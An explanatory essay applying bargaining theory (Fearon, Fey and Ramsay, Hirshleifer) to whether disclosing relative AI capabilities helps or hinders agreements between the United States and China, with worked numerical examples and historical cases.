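# Whether transparency about relative AI capabilities helps or hinders agreement between states

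## What states might disclose about their AI, and what they might agree on

Transparency about relative AI capabilities is the extent to which rival states know how their abilities to build and use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) compare. It matters for any agreement on AI between great powers, especially the United States and China, because a state's readiness to sign depends partly on whether it thinks it is ahead. Some researchers expect states that know the ranking to reach agreement more easily, while others expect this knowledge to remove at least one state's reason to compromise.

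Suppose two governments each run a large AI programme and neither knows which is ahead. A body they both trust offers to test their best systems and give both of them the results. One adviser urges her government to accept. She argues that each side may now think itself the stronger, and that two governments that both expect to win will both ask for too much. Once they know the ranking, they can lower their demands until they are compatible. Her colleague would turn the offer down, arguing that while nobody knows who will win, both governments have something to fear and might settle for a share. The results would remove that fear for the government that is ahead, leaving it less reason to settle.

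Both advisers' views have counterparts in the literature. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Oscar Delaney thinks that common knowledge of the most advanced capabilities probably makes war less likely, though he allows that a country might also become more alarmed by what it learned. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that great powers can strike some valuable deals only while the outcome is uncertain, and that it is too late to negotiate them once one power has pulled ahead. Part of the disagreement disappears once we specify what the governments would disclose and what they are trying to agree on.

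### Five things a state might disclose

The test in the example would reveal the **present level of capability**, meaning what each state's best systems can do now. Comparing two states' levels gives the capability gap between the leader (the state that is ahead) and the laggard (the state that is behind), which analysts express in months, computing power or test performance. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, for instance, takes American models to be around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, proposes that governments tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal systems have become. Outsiders can learn much more about the data centres than about the systems. Delaney points out that satellite images allow a fair estimate of a data centre's capacity but do not show which algorithms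 it runs.

Today's gap in capability may be a poor guide to next year's, so states might separately disclose their **likely path of capability**, including chips on order, data centres under construction and research that makes AI cheaper to train. To work out how much notice a state should give before leaving a treaty, Finke imagines a country far behind the signatories that obtains enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and begins to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took around four months. Tests of that country's current models would show it far behind until it drew roughly level. Even if two governments shared all their hardware records, they would have only a loose idea of their future capabilities, because training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability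 falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a training run (the long computation that produces a model) occupies 60,000 chips today, an equally good one would occupy 20,000 in a year's time at the low estimate and 1,000 at the high one.

A state can also disclose its **compliance with a rule**. Mark Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) works through the case in which states A and B promise to declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computation. Monitors check whether they keep the promise, using chip inventories and tamper-evident records of use. Daley stresses that such a regime governs a warning indicator and does not measure capability, since more efficient algorithms might let a run below the threshold produce what the threshold was meant to prevent. B could therefore be certain that A has kept every rule without knowing which of them is ahead. Many governments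 would prefer that arrangement. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because it needs monitoring that shows enough to assure a rival of compliance but too little to threaten the inspected state's security.

Unlike the measurements above, which only report the gap in capabilities, the **techniques** behind a system, including those that make it safer, can change that gap once shared. Rivals have nonetheless shared techniques. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. AI safety methods are often harder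 to separate from the capabilities of the system. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers value it for safety, but it also improves the model's performance, so a leader that shared such a method might help the laggard catch up.

The last kind of disclosure is **evidence of a shared danger**. A government might discover that its newest model can break into critical software, and tell its rival because an accident would hurt both. Such a warning may also reveal something about who is ahead. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) shows why, using a mathematical model of two competing laboratories. One laboratory finds proof of a hazard and decides whether to publish it. Publishing the proof makes the competitor see haste as riskier. But dangerous findings turn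 up more often in advanced projects, so the warning also raises the competitor's estimate of the sender's progress and of the value of catching up. If danger is a strong enough sign of progress, the competitor speeds up in response at least some of the time, even though it believes the warning. Laboratories with the most valuable leads foresee this and withhold their findings more often than others.

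Ding gives the example of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement revealed both a hazard and Anthropic's progress. Ding's model concerns firms, whereas governments have concerns other than market share. It also assumes that the competitor can still contest the lead. If the lead were insurmountable, the same news would discourage the competitor from investing.

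### Four kinds of agreement

The most basic bargain is to **avoid war or sabotage**. A state could have a motive to attack if it expected AI to give a rival a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states. To hold back, the lagging state would want some assurance about how the leader would behave later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores commitments that the United States could make about how it would use powerful AI, to lower the risk of preventive war, which a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. The drawback for the leader is that such commitments might help adversaries coerce it. For this bargain, current test scores matter less than where capabilities are heading and what the leader intends.

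**Mutual limits on development** would require more of states. Under the regime that Barnett describes, states would prohibit training runs above a fixed amount of computation, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would undermine the threshold, and let other states verify all of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition to keep anyone from advancing towards superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities, and each would keep its own independent means of checking the other. The essential disclosure under such a treaty is whether each state is complying. Relative capabilities matter earlier, when governments decide whether to sign, because the leader gives up the chance to extend its lead and the laggard the chance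 to close it. Finke therefore expects signatories' incentives to depend, perhaps sensitively, on the capability gap.

In an agreement on the **sharing of future benefits**, the parties divide what advanced AI will bring before they know who will control it. Forethought sketches a deal in which the United States and China each accept a fixed share of future resources while either might still come to dominate. The deal works like mutual insurance. Two households can agree to share the cost of a fire as long as neither knows whose house will burn, but a household that learned its own house was safe would have little reason to keep paying in. Similarly, each state is insuring against ending up behind, so disclosing which one is ahead could weaken the leader's reason to take part.

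States might also agree on **modest steps such as warning channels**. ABC News (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported one in September 2026, for communicating about AI-related incidents. Such a channel requires little, and two governments can set one up without any view on which of them leads. Daley's declared training runs follow the same idea but require more. Each side develops AI as it pleases but tells the other what it is about to do. He regards this as a weaker bargain than a cap on capability but still a useful one, and finds it most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last. Relative capability can still matter here, because a leader that expected a lasting and decisive advantage would have no incentive to give the laggard time to respond.

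### The bargaining range

Any of these agreements has to beat the alternative for both sides. The bargaining range is the set of deals that both sides prefer to having no deal, and the standard way to picture it comes from the political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Two states dispute a prize of 100 dollars. They can divide it peacefully or fight for all of it. A fight costs each of them 20 dollars, and each has an even chance of winning, so that fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 dollars to either side. Neither will accept less than 30 in a settlement, and anything that leaves both with more than 30 is better than a fight:

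```
A's share of the 100 dollars

0 -- A would rather fight -- 30 -- both prefer the deal -- 70 -- B would rather fight -- 100
```

In general, if A would win with probability *p*, and the costs of fighting to the two sides, as fractions of the prize, are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the bargaining range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. This holds for states that care only about the average result; states that dislike gambling have a wider range. The costs create room for a deal because a settlement avoids them and the two sides can divide the saving. In bargaining over AI, the alternative to a deal need not be war. For a treaty on limits, it is usually a continued race, which is expensive and risks accidents, and a government that gives little weight to the expense and the risk will see little to bargain over. Daley acknowledges that his analysis of monitoring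 assumes a bargaining range and does not establish one.

Whether the parties find a deal in that range can depend on what they know. Suppose each of Fearon's states is sure it would win. Each then values the fight at 80 dollars and will accept no less, but no division of 100 dollars gives 80 to both. Such beliefs can arise from private information, meaning what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. A government that has seen its own secret model but not its rival's may sincerely overrate its chances. Disclosure can then make a deal possible again, so the adviser who wanted the test is right in this case.

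Her colleague means a different kind of ignorance, shared uncertainty, in which neither side knows who will come out ahead and both give similar odds. In the diagram above, both states put the odds at even and the range is still 40 dollars wide, so not knowing the winner does no harm. The phrase "neither government knows who is ahead" therefore covers two different cases, and the same test could rescue a bargain in one and disturb it in the other.

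The test would first change the terms of a deal. Suppose it gives A an 80 per cent chance of winning, the figure Delaney uses for his imaginary countries Strongland and Weakville. In Fearon's example, A will now take no less than 60 dollars, while B, for whom a fight is now worth nothing, would accept any positive amount. A's share can therefore fall between 60 and 100 dollars, a range as wide as before but one that no longer includes an even split. If the test shows that A is certain to win, the range shrinks to between 80 and 100, and its width is the 20 dollars that A would save by not fighting. If fighting would cost A only one dollar, the range shrinks to one dollar. The claim that a known leader loses interest in compromise is therefore strongest where the leader is sure of victory and expects to lose little in winning. A leader that fears an accident in the race, or a war along the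 way, still has something to gain from a deal.

A deal can also lie well inside the range and fail because nobody expects it to last. Theorists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would like the deal, but one of them would later gain by breaking it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the cost of fighting always leaves some settlement that both states prefer, but that in these cases they cannot bind themselves to it because no authority above them enforces their promises. Suppose A and B split 100 dollars evenly every year because they are equally strong. A forecast then shows that in two years B would win a fight four times out of five. From that year on, B can hold out for at least 60 dollars, and A knows this today. The forecast undermines the even split that the test of present capability supported, although both were accurate.

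Whether an AI agreement holds depends largely on how much a state could gain by breaking it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips that could help to enforce international rules, compares possible agreements to find which would least increase the first defector's probability of winning the race. Compliance monitoring can reduce the defector's gain if it exposes the breach early enough for the other side to catch up. It cannot help once the defector has a decisive strategic advantage, because nobody can then punish it. Delaney estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which alone developed superintelligence would gain such an advantage, and he considers the commitment problem a more serious cause of war than hidden strength.

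## How hidden strength makes deals fail

Disclosure addresses hidden strength more directly than it addresses any other obstacle to a deal. The idea that hidden strength causes wars is older than the mathematical models of bargaining. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey wrote that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Fearon accepted that such a disagreement can make a deal fail, but he thought Blainey had not answered the hardest question, which is why two rational governments would go on disagreeing when it harms them both so much.

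His answer starts from the bargaining range, since governments that fight have failed to find or agree on a deal inside it. Suppose A thinks it would win with probability *p*, and B thinks it would win with probability *r*. If they agree about the odds, *p* + *r* = 1, and if both are optimistic, the sum is higher. A will then accept no less than *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B no less than *r* − *c*<sub>B</sub>, where *c* is each side's cost of fighting. No division satisfies both if their combined overconfidence, *p* + *r* − 1, exceeds the combined cost of a fight, *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>. In the dispute over 100 dollars, where fighting costs each side 20, two states that each put their chances at 65 per cent want at least 45 dollars each and can still settle, but at 75 per cent each wants at least 55 and they cannot.

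Governments may disagree about the odds because national pride inflates their estimates, and Blainey put much of the blame on moods of this kind. They may also disagree because their analysts read the same complicated evidence differently. Fearon set both reasons aside because he wanted to know whether perfectly rational governments could still end up at war. Following the economist John Harsanyi, he held that two rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. Perfectly rational governments can therefore disagree only if at least one has private information, perhaps about the quality of its troops, its battle plan or what an ally will fight for.

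Private information alone does not explain war. Each government knows that its rival's secrets make its own estimate unreliable. If they shared what they knew, they would reach a common estimate and could see which deals were better than fighting. So the cause must be whatever stops them from sharing it honestly, which Fearon traced to the bargaining itself. A government wants to avoid war, but it also wants good terms. By exaggerating its strength it may win concessions, and by hiding its strength it may keep a rival from preparing. Delaney gives the example of the Soviet Union, which reportedly flew the same fighter planes over its military parades more than once, circling back beyond the horizon, so that foreign observers would count too many.

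### One offer to a leader of unknown strength

A deal can fail even when both sides reason correctly. In a simple example, a leader and a laggard dispute a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. The leader's chance of winning is either 0.6 or 0.9. The leader knows which, but the laggard knows only that the two are equally likely. The laggard makes one offer, and the leader either accepts it or fights.

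A leader with a 0.6 chance of winning can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a fight, so it accepts any offer of at least 0.5. A leader with a 0.9 chance accepts nothing below 0.8. Only those two offers are worth considering, because an offer between them gives the weaker leader more than it needs, and the stronger one still rejects it.

| The laggard offers | Weaker leader (0.6) | Stronger leader (0.9) | Laggard's average |
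|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | accepts; laggard keeps 0.2 | accepts; laggard keeps 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | accepts; laggard keeps 0.5 | fights; laggard expects 0 | 0.25 |

The generous offer guarantees peace, but the laggard does better on average with the low one, so it makes the low offer. Conflict follows half the time, even though neither side has made a mistake. The laggard knows that it may be provoking a fight it will probably lose, but the chance that the leader is weaker makes the risk worth taking.

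Now suppose a trusted test reveals the leader's strength. The laggard offers 0.5 to a weaker leader and 0.8 to a stronger one, and both accept, so there is no conflict. The laggard's average rises from 0.25 to 0.35. The leader gains nothing, because a weaker leader still gets 0.5 and a stronger one gets by agreement the 0.8 it would otherwise have got by fighting. The laggard receives the whole gain because it makes the only offer. If the two had agreed beforehand to split whatever they saved by not fighting, the leader would receive 0.6 or 0.9, and a stronger leader would have a reason to want the test.

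The result also depends on what the laggard initially believes. Let *q* be the chance it assigns to the leader being the stronger type. Offering 0.5 gives the laggard 0.5 × (1 − *q*) on average, which is less than the certain 0.2 from offering 0.8 when *q* is above 0.6. The laggard then offers 0.8 to both types, and there is no conflict for disclosure to prevent. The test would only shift 0.3 from a weaker leader to the laggard, because that leader would receive 0.5 instead of 0.8.

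Hidden strength therefore makes deals fail only when the uninformed side is hopeful enough that its rival is weak to risk demanding too much. A side that is frightened enough makes large concessions to keep the peace, so the state with the most to lose from an accurate test of strength is one that its rivals overestimate. A government that knew its lead in AI was only months, but whose rivals believed it was years, would have good reason to refuse the test even though it was ahead.

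### Why a leader's word is not enough

The leader cannot avoid the conflict just by telling the laggard how strong it is. If saying "I am strong" raised the offer from 0.5 to 0.8, a weaker leader would say it too, so the laggard would learn nothing from the claim. Fearon proves a general version of this for a state facing a demand from a rival. If the state loses nothing by announcing its position, and the rival does not pick its demands at random, the rival demands the same amount whatever it hears, and the risk of war is the same as if the state had said nothing.

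His main illustration is the crisis of July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July that his government would not accept Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. The warning did little to change minds in Berlin, where the German secretary of state, Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London three days earlier that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The warning was sincere, but Russia would have given the same one if it had been bluffing. Germany's chancellor, meanwhile, concealed how firmly he backed Austria because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. As a result, Britain's foreign secretary may not have realised until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning, and by then Austria and Germany would have found it harder to back down.

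A signal is credible when a weaker or less determined state would not want to send it. In the offer example, a weaker leader gains 0.3 by passing for a strong one, so it will copy any signal that reduces its payoff by less than that. The stronger leader also needs a reason to send the signal, and it has none when the laggard never offers more than 0.8. According to Fearon, governments commonly send costly signals by building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops in a foreign land, or making public promises that would embarrass them at home if they backed down.

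Such signals can themselves lead to war. Mobilising an army shows resolve because it might start a war, a risk that a less determined government would avoid. A state may therefore risk a war it does not want to show that it would fight one. In the extreme case, Fearon suggests, a state may use war itself as the signal. A rising state may seek a war to prove that it is stronger than others think, and a state in apparent decline may fight to show how much strength it has left.

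A test by a body that both sides trust would avoid this problem, because it would not depend on anyone's word or willingness to take a risk. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, concludes from past cases that soldiers and leaders have found many ways to reveal their capabilities credibly without giving up much. If he is right, some states could prove their strength but prefer not to, so the difficulty of being believed cannot fully explain secrecy.

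### Why states keep their strength hidden

One reason hidden strength makes deals fail is that proving an advantage can destroy it. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, and most European observers agreed. When Japan's leaders met on 4 February to decide whether to fight, their chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to far more than 100%. The tsar and his advisers did not want a war in Asia, but they refused to make any real compromise over Korea or Manchuria because they assumed that such a weak opponent would have to settle for less.

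Fearon traces much of the disagreement to things that only the Japanese knew. Their intelligence service had given them a clear picture of Russian forces in the region, and they understood far better than the Russians how much a decade of reform and training had improved their own army. He thinks they might have shared this knowledge if that could have made the Russians compromise. But a general statement about the quality of their troops would have convinced nobody, and a detailed account of how they meant to win would have helped Russia to stop them, because their even chance of winning depended on surprise.

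States also have a reason to create secrets where none existed. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two states that start with no private information. They invest in military capacity, then bargain, and go to war if the bargaining fails. Meirowitz and Sartori show that, across a large class of such models, each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its exact capacity, even though this uncertainty creates a risk of war.

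Suppose the leader in the offer example can pay 0.1 to raise its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.9, and the laggard cannot see whether it has done so. The leader then gains by doing the opposite of what the laggard expects. If the laggard were sure that the leader had paid, it would offer 0.8, and the leader would do better not to pay, because it would get the same offer and keep the 0.1. If the laggard were sure that the leader had not paid, it would offer 0.5, and the leader would do better to pay and fight, which would bring it 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

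In the only stable outcome, both sides are unpredictable. The leader builds up its strength 60 per cent of the time, which leaves the laggard indifferent between its two offers. The laggard makes the generous offer two thirds of the time, which leaves the leader indifferent about building. Conflict breaks out whenever a strong leader receives a low offer, which happens in one case out of five.

If the laggard could see the leader's choice, the leader would always build, the laggard would always offer 0.8, and they would never fight. But the leader would still average 0.7 and the laggard 0.2, because the losses from occasional conflict under secrecy equal the savings from building less often. In this example, an outsider who cared about peace would want openness more than either state does.

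### When peace is possible without disclosure

So far the laggard has made one offer and the leader has answered it. Real governments can make counter-offers, call in mediators, or walk out and come back, and a better procedure might avoid war without anyone revealing a secret. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, worked out when such a procedure exists. They used the revelation principle, a theorem which shows that any bargaining procedure has an equivalent in which each state reports its secret and has no reason to lie. If none of these honest procedures can achieve a result, no other procedure can either. Their main condition is that agreements are voluntary, so a state can always fight if it expects to do better by fighting.

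Whether peace can be guaranteed depends on what is hidden. If the states know the odds of victory and are unsure only about each other's costs or resolve, some procedure can always guarantee it. An arbitrator can propose a division that matches the odds, such as 0.6 to one side and 0.4 to the other, and each side will prefer this to fighting because war is costly. But a procedure that guarantees peace has to give determined and reluctant states the same terms on average, so a state can profit from its resolve only if there is some chance of war. If determined states got better terms, reluctant ones would pose as determined, since doing so would carry no risk of war.

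Hidden strength is a harder problem because a secret about one side's strength also changes what the other side can expect from a war. Fey and Ramsay prove that no procedure can guarantee peace if the total cost of war is below a certain threshold. The threshold depends on the strongest version of each state that its rival thinks possible. It is the sum of the chances of winning that each of these two would give itself, minus 1. This is the combined overconfidence from the start of the section, measured for the two most confident governments that might be negotiating.

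In the offer example with even odds, the strongest possible leader puts its chance of winning at 0.9. The laggard, which has no secrets, puts its own at 0.25, so the threshold is 0.9 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.15. A conflict costs the two sides more than this, 0.2 in total, so some procedure must be able to keep the peace. A mediator could propose 0.82 for the leader and 0.18 for the laggard. Both would accept without disclosing anything, because even the stronger leader expects only 0.8 from fighting and the laggard expects only 0.15. The original conflict therefore arose partly from the rules, which left the laggard free to gamble. The laggard would rather keep that freedom, which is worth 0.25 to it, than take the mediator's 0.18.

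If conflict cost each side only 0.05, mediation could not guarantee peace. The stronger leader would insist on 0.85 and the laggard on 0.20, for a total of 1.05, which is more than the whole prize. The remaining options are to reveal the leader's strength or to bring in outside money. Fey and Ramsay note that a third party, such as an international organisation or a superpower, could subsidise the settlement. Here, a subsidy of 0.05 would be enough.

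The need for disclosure in AI agreements therefore depends on how bad the alternative is. Two nuclear powers bargaining to avoid a war have a great deal to lose, so a good mediator might broker a deal without knowing who is ahead. If failure only means that the race continues, and both governments see little downside to racing, the same secrets are more likely to prevent a deal.

Fey and Ramsay assume that either state can start a war alone, and they point out that models in which both must choose to fight produce different results. Their assumption fits both an attack on a rival's data centres and an AI race, which one government can continue whatever the other wants.

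### When a little information is worse than none

The test in the offer example was always right, but no real estimate of a rival's strength can be. *Learning to Fight* (Fey, 2015) examines information that is accurate on average but noisy. In the model, the state making the offer initially considers every probability of its winning from 0 to 1 equally likely, while its opponent knows the true probability. If the two sides' combined losses from war would be 0.2, that state's best offer leads to war 80 per cent of the time.

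Suppose this state receives one piece of evidence, such as the result of a skirmish or a spy's report, which is more likely to be favourable the stronger the state is. If the evidence is unfavourable, the state becomes less uncertain, since the variance of its estimate falls from 1/12 to 1/18, and it makes a more generous offer. Yet the risk of war rises to 84 per cent, because the opponent is now more likely to be strong enough to refuse even that offer. At the same costs, favourable evidence lowers the risk to about 67 per cent, so in this example the evidence still helps on average. Unfavourable evidence raises the risk whenever the total cost of war is less than a quarter of the prize.

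Transparency need not help on average. If the laggard in the earlier example thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the leader is strong, it offers 0.8 without a test and there is never a conflict. Suppose it now has a test that identifies the leader's type correctly 70 per cent of the time. When the result is "weak", the laggard lowers its estimate of the chance that the leader is strong to 50 per cent, which is low enough for it to risk offering 0.5. Strong leaders that the test has misjudged reject this offer and fight, which happens 21 per cent of the time. A test that was right 95 per cent of the time would still lead to conflict in 3.5 per cent of cases. Further improvements in accuracy would reduce this risk, but only a perfect test would remove it.

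More evidence does not reliably solve this problem. Fey shows that uncertainty and the risk of war both vanish in the very long run. For some parameter values, however, a state is almost certain to receive a long series of signals that leaves the risk higher than at the start. He cites related work by Philip Arena and Scott Wolford, in which a government sensibly pays for intelligence and may then receive a report that makes war more likely. For AI rivals, the effect of more evidence depends on how well a test or joint estimate can distinguish a strong programme from a weak one. A rough estimate is most dangerous where the laggard was already cautious, because it may give the laggard false hope.

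### What the evidence from past disputes supports

These mechanisms are difficult to test on real wars. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, points out that governments can be uncertain only when both war and peace are possible. If historians could tell from the public record which disputes were going to end in war, the governments involved could have done so too. Statistical studies therefore test whether conflict is more common under conditions that should generally make rivals more uncertain.

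Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, combined a model of a single offer, much like the one above, with a statistical analysis of militarised conflict. He found that states have the most trouble judging each other when they are close to equal in strength, and that this makes conflict more likely. If one army is ten times the size of the other, a few secrets will not change who wins, but between near equals they might. If the same is true of AI, disclosure would prevent the most conflict when the capability gap is small.

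Reed's evidence is indirect, because he infers how uncertain the rivals were from how evenly matched they looked. *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* criticises this kind of measure as imprecise and ill suited to the theory. It also argues that a different kind of uncertainty should have the opposite effect. When the role of chance in war makes the outcome harder for everyone to predict, states should on average become more prudent. This is closer to shared uncertainty than to private information, so the two results do not contradict each other. But they suggest that a government deciding whether to publish the ranking needs to know which kind of uncertainty it would remove.

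Spy satellites provide a more direct test of openness. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) examined pairs of states between 1950 and 2010 and counted militarised disputes with high casualties. Such disputes were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or the potential target had reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was especially strong when both did. In a summary for the Lowy Institute, Early and Gartzke add that the finding holds after allowing for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

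Early and Gartzke attribute the effect to the fact that satellites spy in the open. A government that learns of a gap in a rival's defences from a human spy cannot use the discovery in bargaining, because the rival would then close the gap. The government is therefore tempted to save the secret for an attack. A satellite keeps working even though its targets know about it, so it creates advantages that both sides can see and neither can easily undo. Early and Gartzke expect such advantages to lead to concessions more often than to war.

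The finding is encouraging for supporters of transparency, but it applies only partly to a ranking of AI capabilities. The states that operated satellites differed from others in many ways, and statistical controls may not account for all of them. Much of the effect may also come from making surprise attacks harder. A government that can see tanks gathering at the border has time to respond, even if it learns nothing new about who would win a long war. The closest equivalent in AI might be early notice that a rival has begun a very large training run.

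Russia's attack on Ukraine in 2022 shows that a state's intentions can stay hidden even when its forces are visible. During the build-up, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that satellites had denied Russia strategic surprise, and that the size of the invasion it would now need might make President Putin hesitate. Russia invaded anyway. In a later article for 360info, they wrote that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails. Russia had not tried to conceal the threat and had used it to press its demands, so many observers thought Putin was bluffing.

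Outsiders could count the troops but could not see whether Putin meant to use them. Fearon had corrected Blainey on this point. He pointed out that two states can agree completely about their relative strength and still go to war because one misjudges how much the other is willing to suffer. Tests of AI models would have the same limit, because they could show what a rival's systems can do but not how far the rival would go to protect its lead or overturn someone else's.

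Research on battles is no more conclusive. Fey cites a study by Kristopher Ramsay that found little support for the idea that fighting ends wars by revealing who is stronger. He also cites one by Jeffrey Kaplow and Erik Gartzke that found preliminary support for a link between less uncertainty and less conflict. He is not surprised by the mixed results. If information sometimes calms a dispute and sometimes worsens it, a study of the average effect may find little.

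### Hidden strength in AI

Delaney applies Fearon's mechanism to AI and concludes that rivals could be wrong about a great deal. He expects software to become even harder to judge from outside as developers keep their most advanced models internal for longer. A government that judged a rival by the products on sale would then be judging an older generation of systems.

He sees spying as one substitute for official disclosure, since a state with a few spies inside its adversary's leading project will have a decent idea of the adversary's capabilities and plans. In the offer example, this could be enough to prevent the conflict, because only the laggard needs to learn the truth. But spies' reports are also the kind of noisy evidence that can lead a cautious laggard to gamble. They also do not create common knowledge, so a leader that does not know what its rival has learned may keep bluffing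 or mistake a well-informed offer for an insult.

Delaney lists greater transparency about frontier AI as one of two important ways to reduce the risk of war, but he thinks the question needs more research because transparency might also alarm the country that receives the information. In the offer example, news that the leader is strong can never cause a war, because the laggard raises its offer to 0.8 and the dispute ends. A real laggard would concede that much only if it expected the leader to remain satisfied with 0.8 in later years, and Delaney doubts that anyone could hold a state with superintelligence to such a bargain.

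## Deals that depend on nobody knowing who will win

In the examples so far, a test of strength could help because one government knew something the other did not. If neither government knows who will win, the same test can remove their reason to make a deal.

An example with two farmers shows why. One farms a hillside, which does well in wet years, and the other farms a valley, which does well in dry years. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and a good harvest is 100 sacks of grain while a bad one is 25. The numbers come from an example by Forethought, which values each harvest at its square root, so each extra sack adds less value than the one before. Without a deal, the expected value of each farmer's harvest is ½ × √100 + ½ × √25 = 7.5. If they agree to pool their grain and share it equally, each gets 62.5 sacks every year, worth about 7.9, so both are better off even though they grow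 no more grain.

A perfect weather forecast would prevent this deal if it came before the farmers signed, because the farmer who expected 100 sacks would refuse to share. Each farmer's prospects, averaged over the two possible forecasts, would then return to 7.5. Each would therefore give up as many as 6.25 sacks to delay the forecast until they had signed.

In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) found this effect in an imaginary market where people hold claims to future corn that pay out in different circumstances. People who dislike risk would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal, before trading begins, which circumstance will occur. Economists now call this the Hirshleifer effect.

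The effect depends on the news being useless for anything except trading. If the forecast also helped both farmers choose better seed, and so raised every harvest by more than a ninth, they would want to hear it even though it destroyed their insurance. A ranking of two national AI programmes mostly shows governments which of them will get more, but evidence that a training method is dangerous lets both governments change what they do, so the case for withholding that evidence is much weaker.

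Hirshleifer points out that people no longer have a reason to fear the news once they have traded. Two governments could likewise sign an agreement first and hold the test afterwards, as long as both were sure the agreement would still bind them.

People who disagree about the future may pay for news that has little use. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs 100 dollars to stage and produces 5 dollars' worth of useful knowledge about which horse is fastest. An owner who is certain of winning expects to make 90 dollars from betting, too little to pay for the race alone. Several such owners will stage it together, although most of them must be wrong. Similarly, two governments that each believe they are ahead in AI might both welcome a test. Their enthusiasm would be a sign that their estimates conflict, in which case a test could help them reach a deal.

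### Negotiating behind a veil

Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan made a related argument about constitutions in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). They argued that when rules will last so long, and cover so many situations, that nobody can tell whom they will favour, each person has a selfish reason to choose rules that treat everyone tolerably. They called this uncertainty a "veil of uncertainty". Unlike the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", it does not require people to imagine that they don't know who they are.

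The political scientist Oran Young applied this idea to international agreements. In *The politics of international regime formation*, Young (1989) asked why states build institutions for some cross-border problems but fail to for others that look similar. He later argued that uncertainty makes agreement easier because countries become less willing to compromise once they know exactly who will win and lose. In *Learning and international environmental agreements*, Kolstad and Ulph (2008) contrast this with the view of the economist Richard Cooper, who drew on the history of public health to argue that countries agree only after most of the uncertainty has gone. The two views are compatible if Young meant uncertainty about who will gain from an agreement and Cooper meant uncertainty about whether the problem is real and what would solve it.

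### Sharing the future at even odds

Forethought applies the insurance argument to the United States and China. In its model, one of them is certain to gain a decisive strategic advantage if they make no deal, and both agree on each side's chance of winning. The winner will control 10,000 units of future resources and the loser 1. Both governments value resources by order of magnitude, so going from 1 unit to 10 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On this logarithmic scale, winning is worth 4 and losing 0, so a chance *p* of winning is worth 4*p*. A government would be equally happy with a guaranteed 10<sup>4*p*</sup> units.

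At even odds, each side values the gamble at only 100 units. Both would therefore do better under any deal that gives each of them more than 100, which leaves a joint gain of 9,800 units to divide. An even split would give each side 5,000, fifty times the value it puts on the gamble. The table shows what happens as one side becomes more likely to win.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader will accept | Least the laggard will accept | Joint gain from a deal |
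|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,580 | 6 | 8,410 |
| 90% | 3,980 | 3 | 6,020 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,690 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 880 |

As the leader's chance of winning rises, the terms shift in its favour long before a deal becomes impossible. When that chance is 80 per cent, the two sides can still secure about six sevenths of the original gain, but the leader now has a much better alternative to a deal and the laggard would settle for almost nothing. The leader will accept an even split until its chance of winning reaches about 92 per cent. At 99 per cent it wants more than nine tenths of everything, though some deal remains acceptable to both sides until the leader is certain to win.

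A rough estimate therefore does little damage to a deal based on shared uncertainty. In the previous section, rough tests were the dangerous ones because they could tempt a cautious laggard to gamble that a leader with a secret was weak, but here neither side has a secret.

Both governments would still do better to sign before any test. Suppose a test will show that one of them has a 99 per cent chance of winning, and neither knows which. If they wait for the result and then divide the joint gain equally, one will end up with about 9,560 units and the other with 440. Before the test, each values that prospect at about 2,050 guaranteed units, but it could have 5,000 by signing at once. If the test were perfect, they would make no deal after it, and each would value the prospect at only 100 units.

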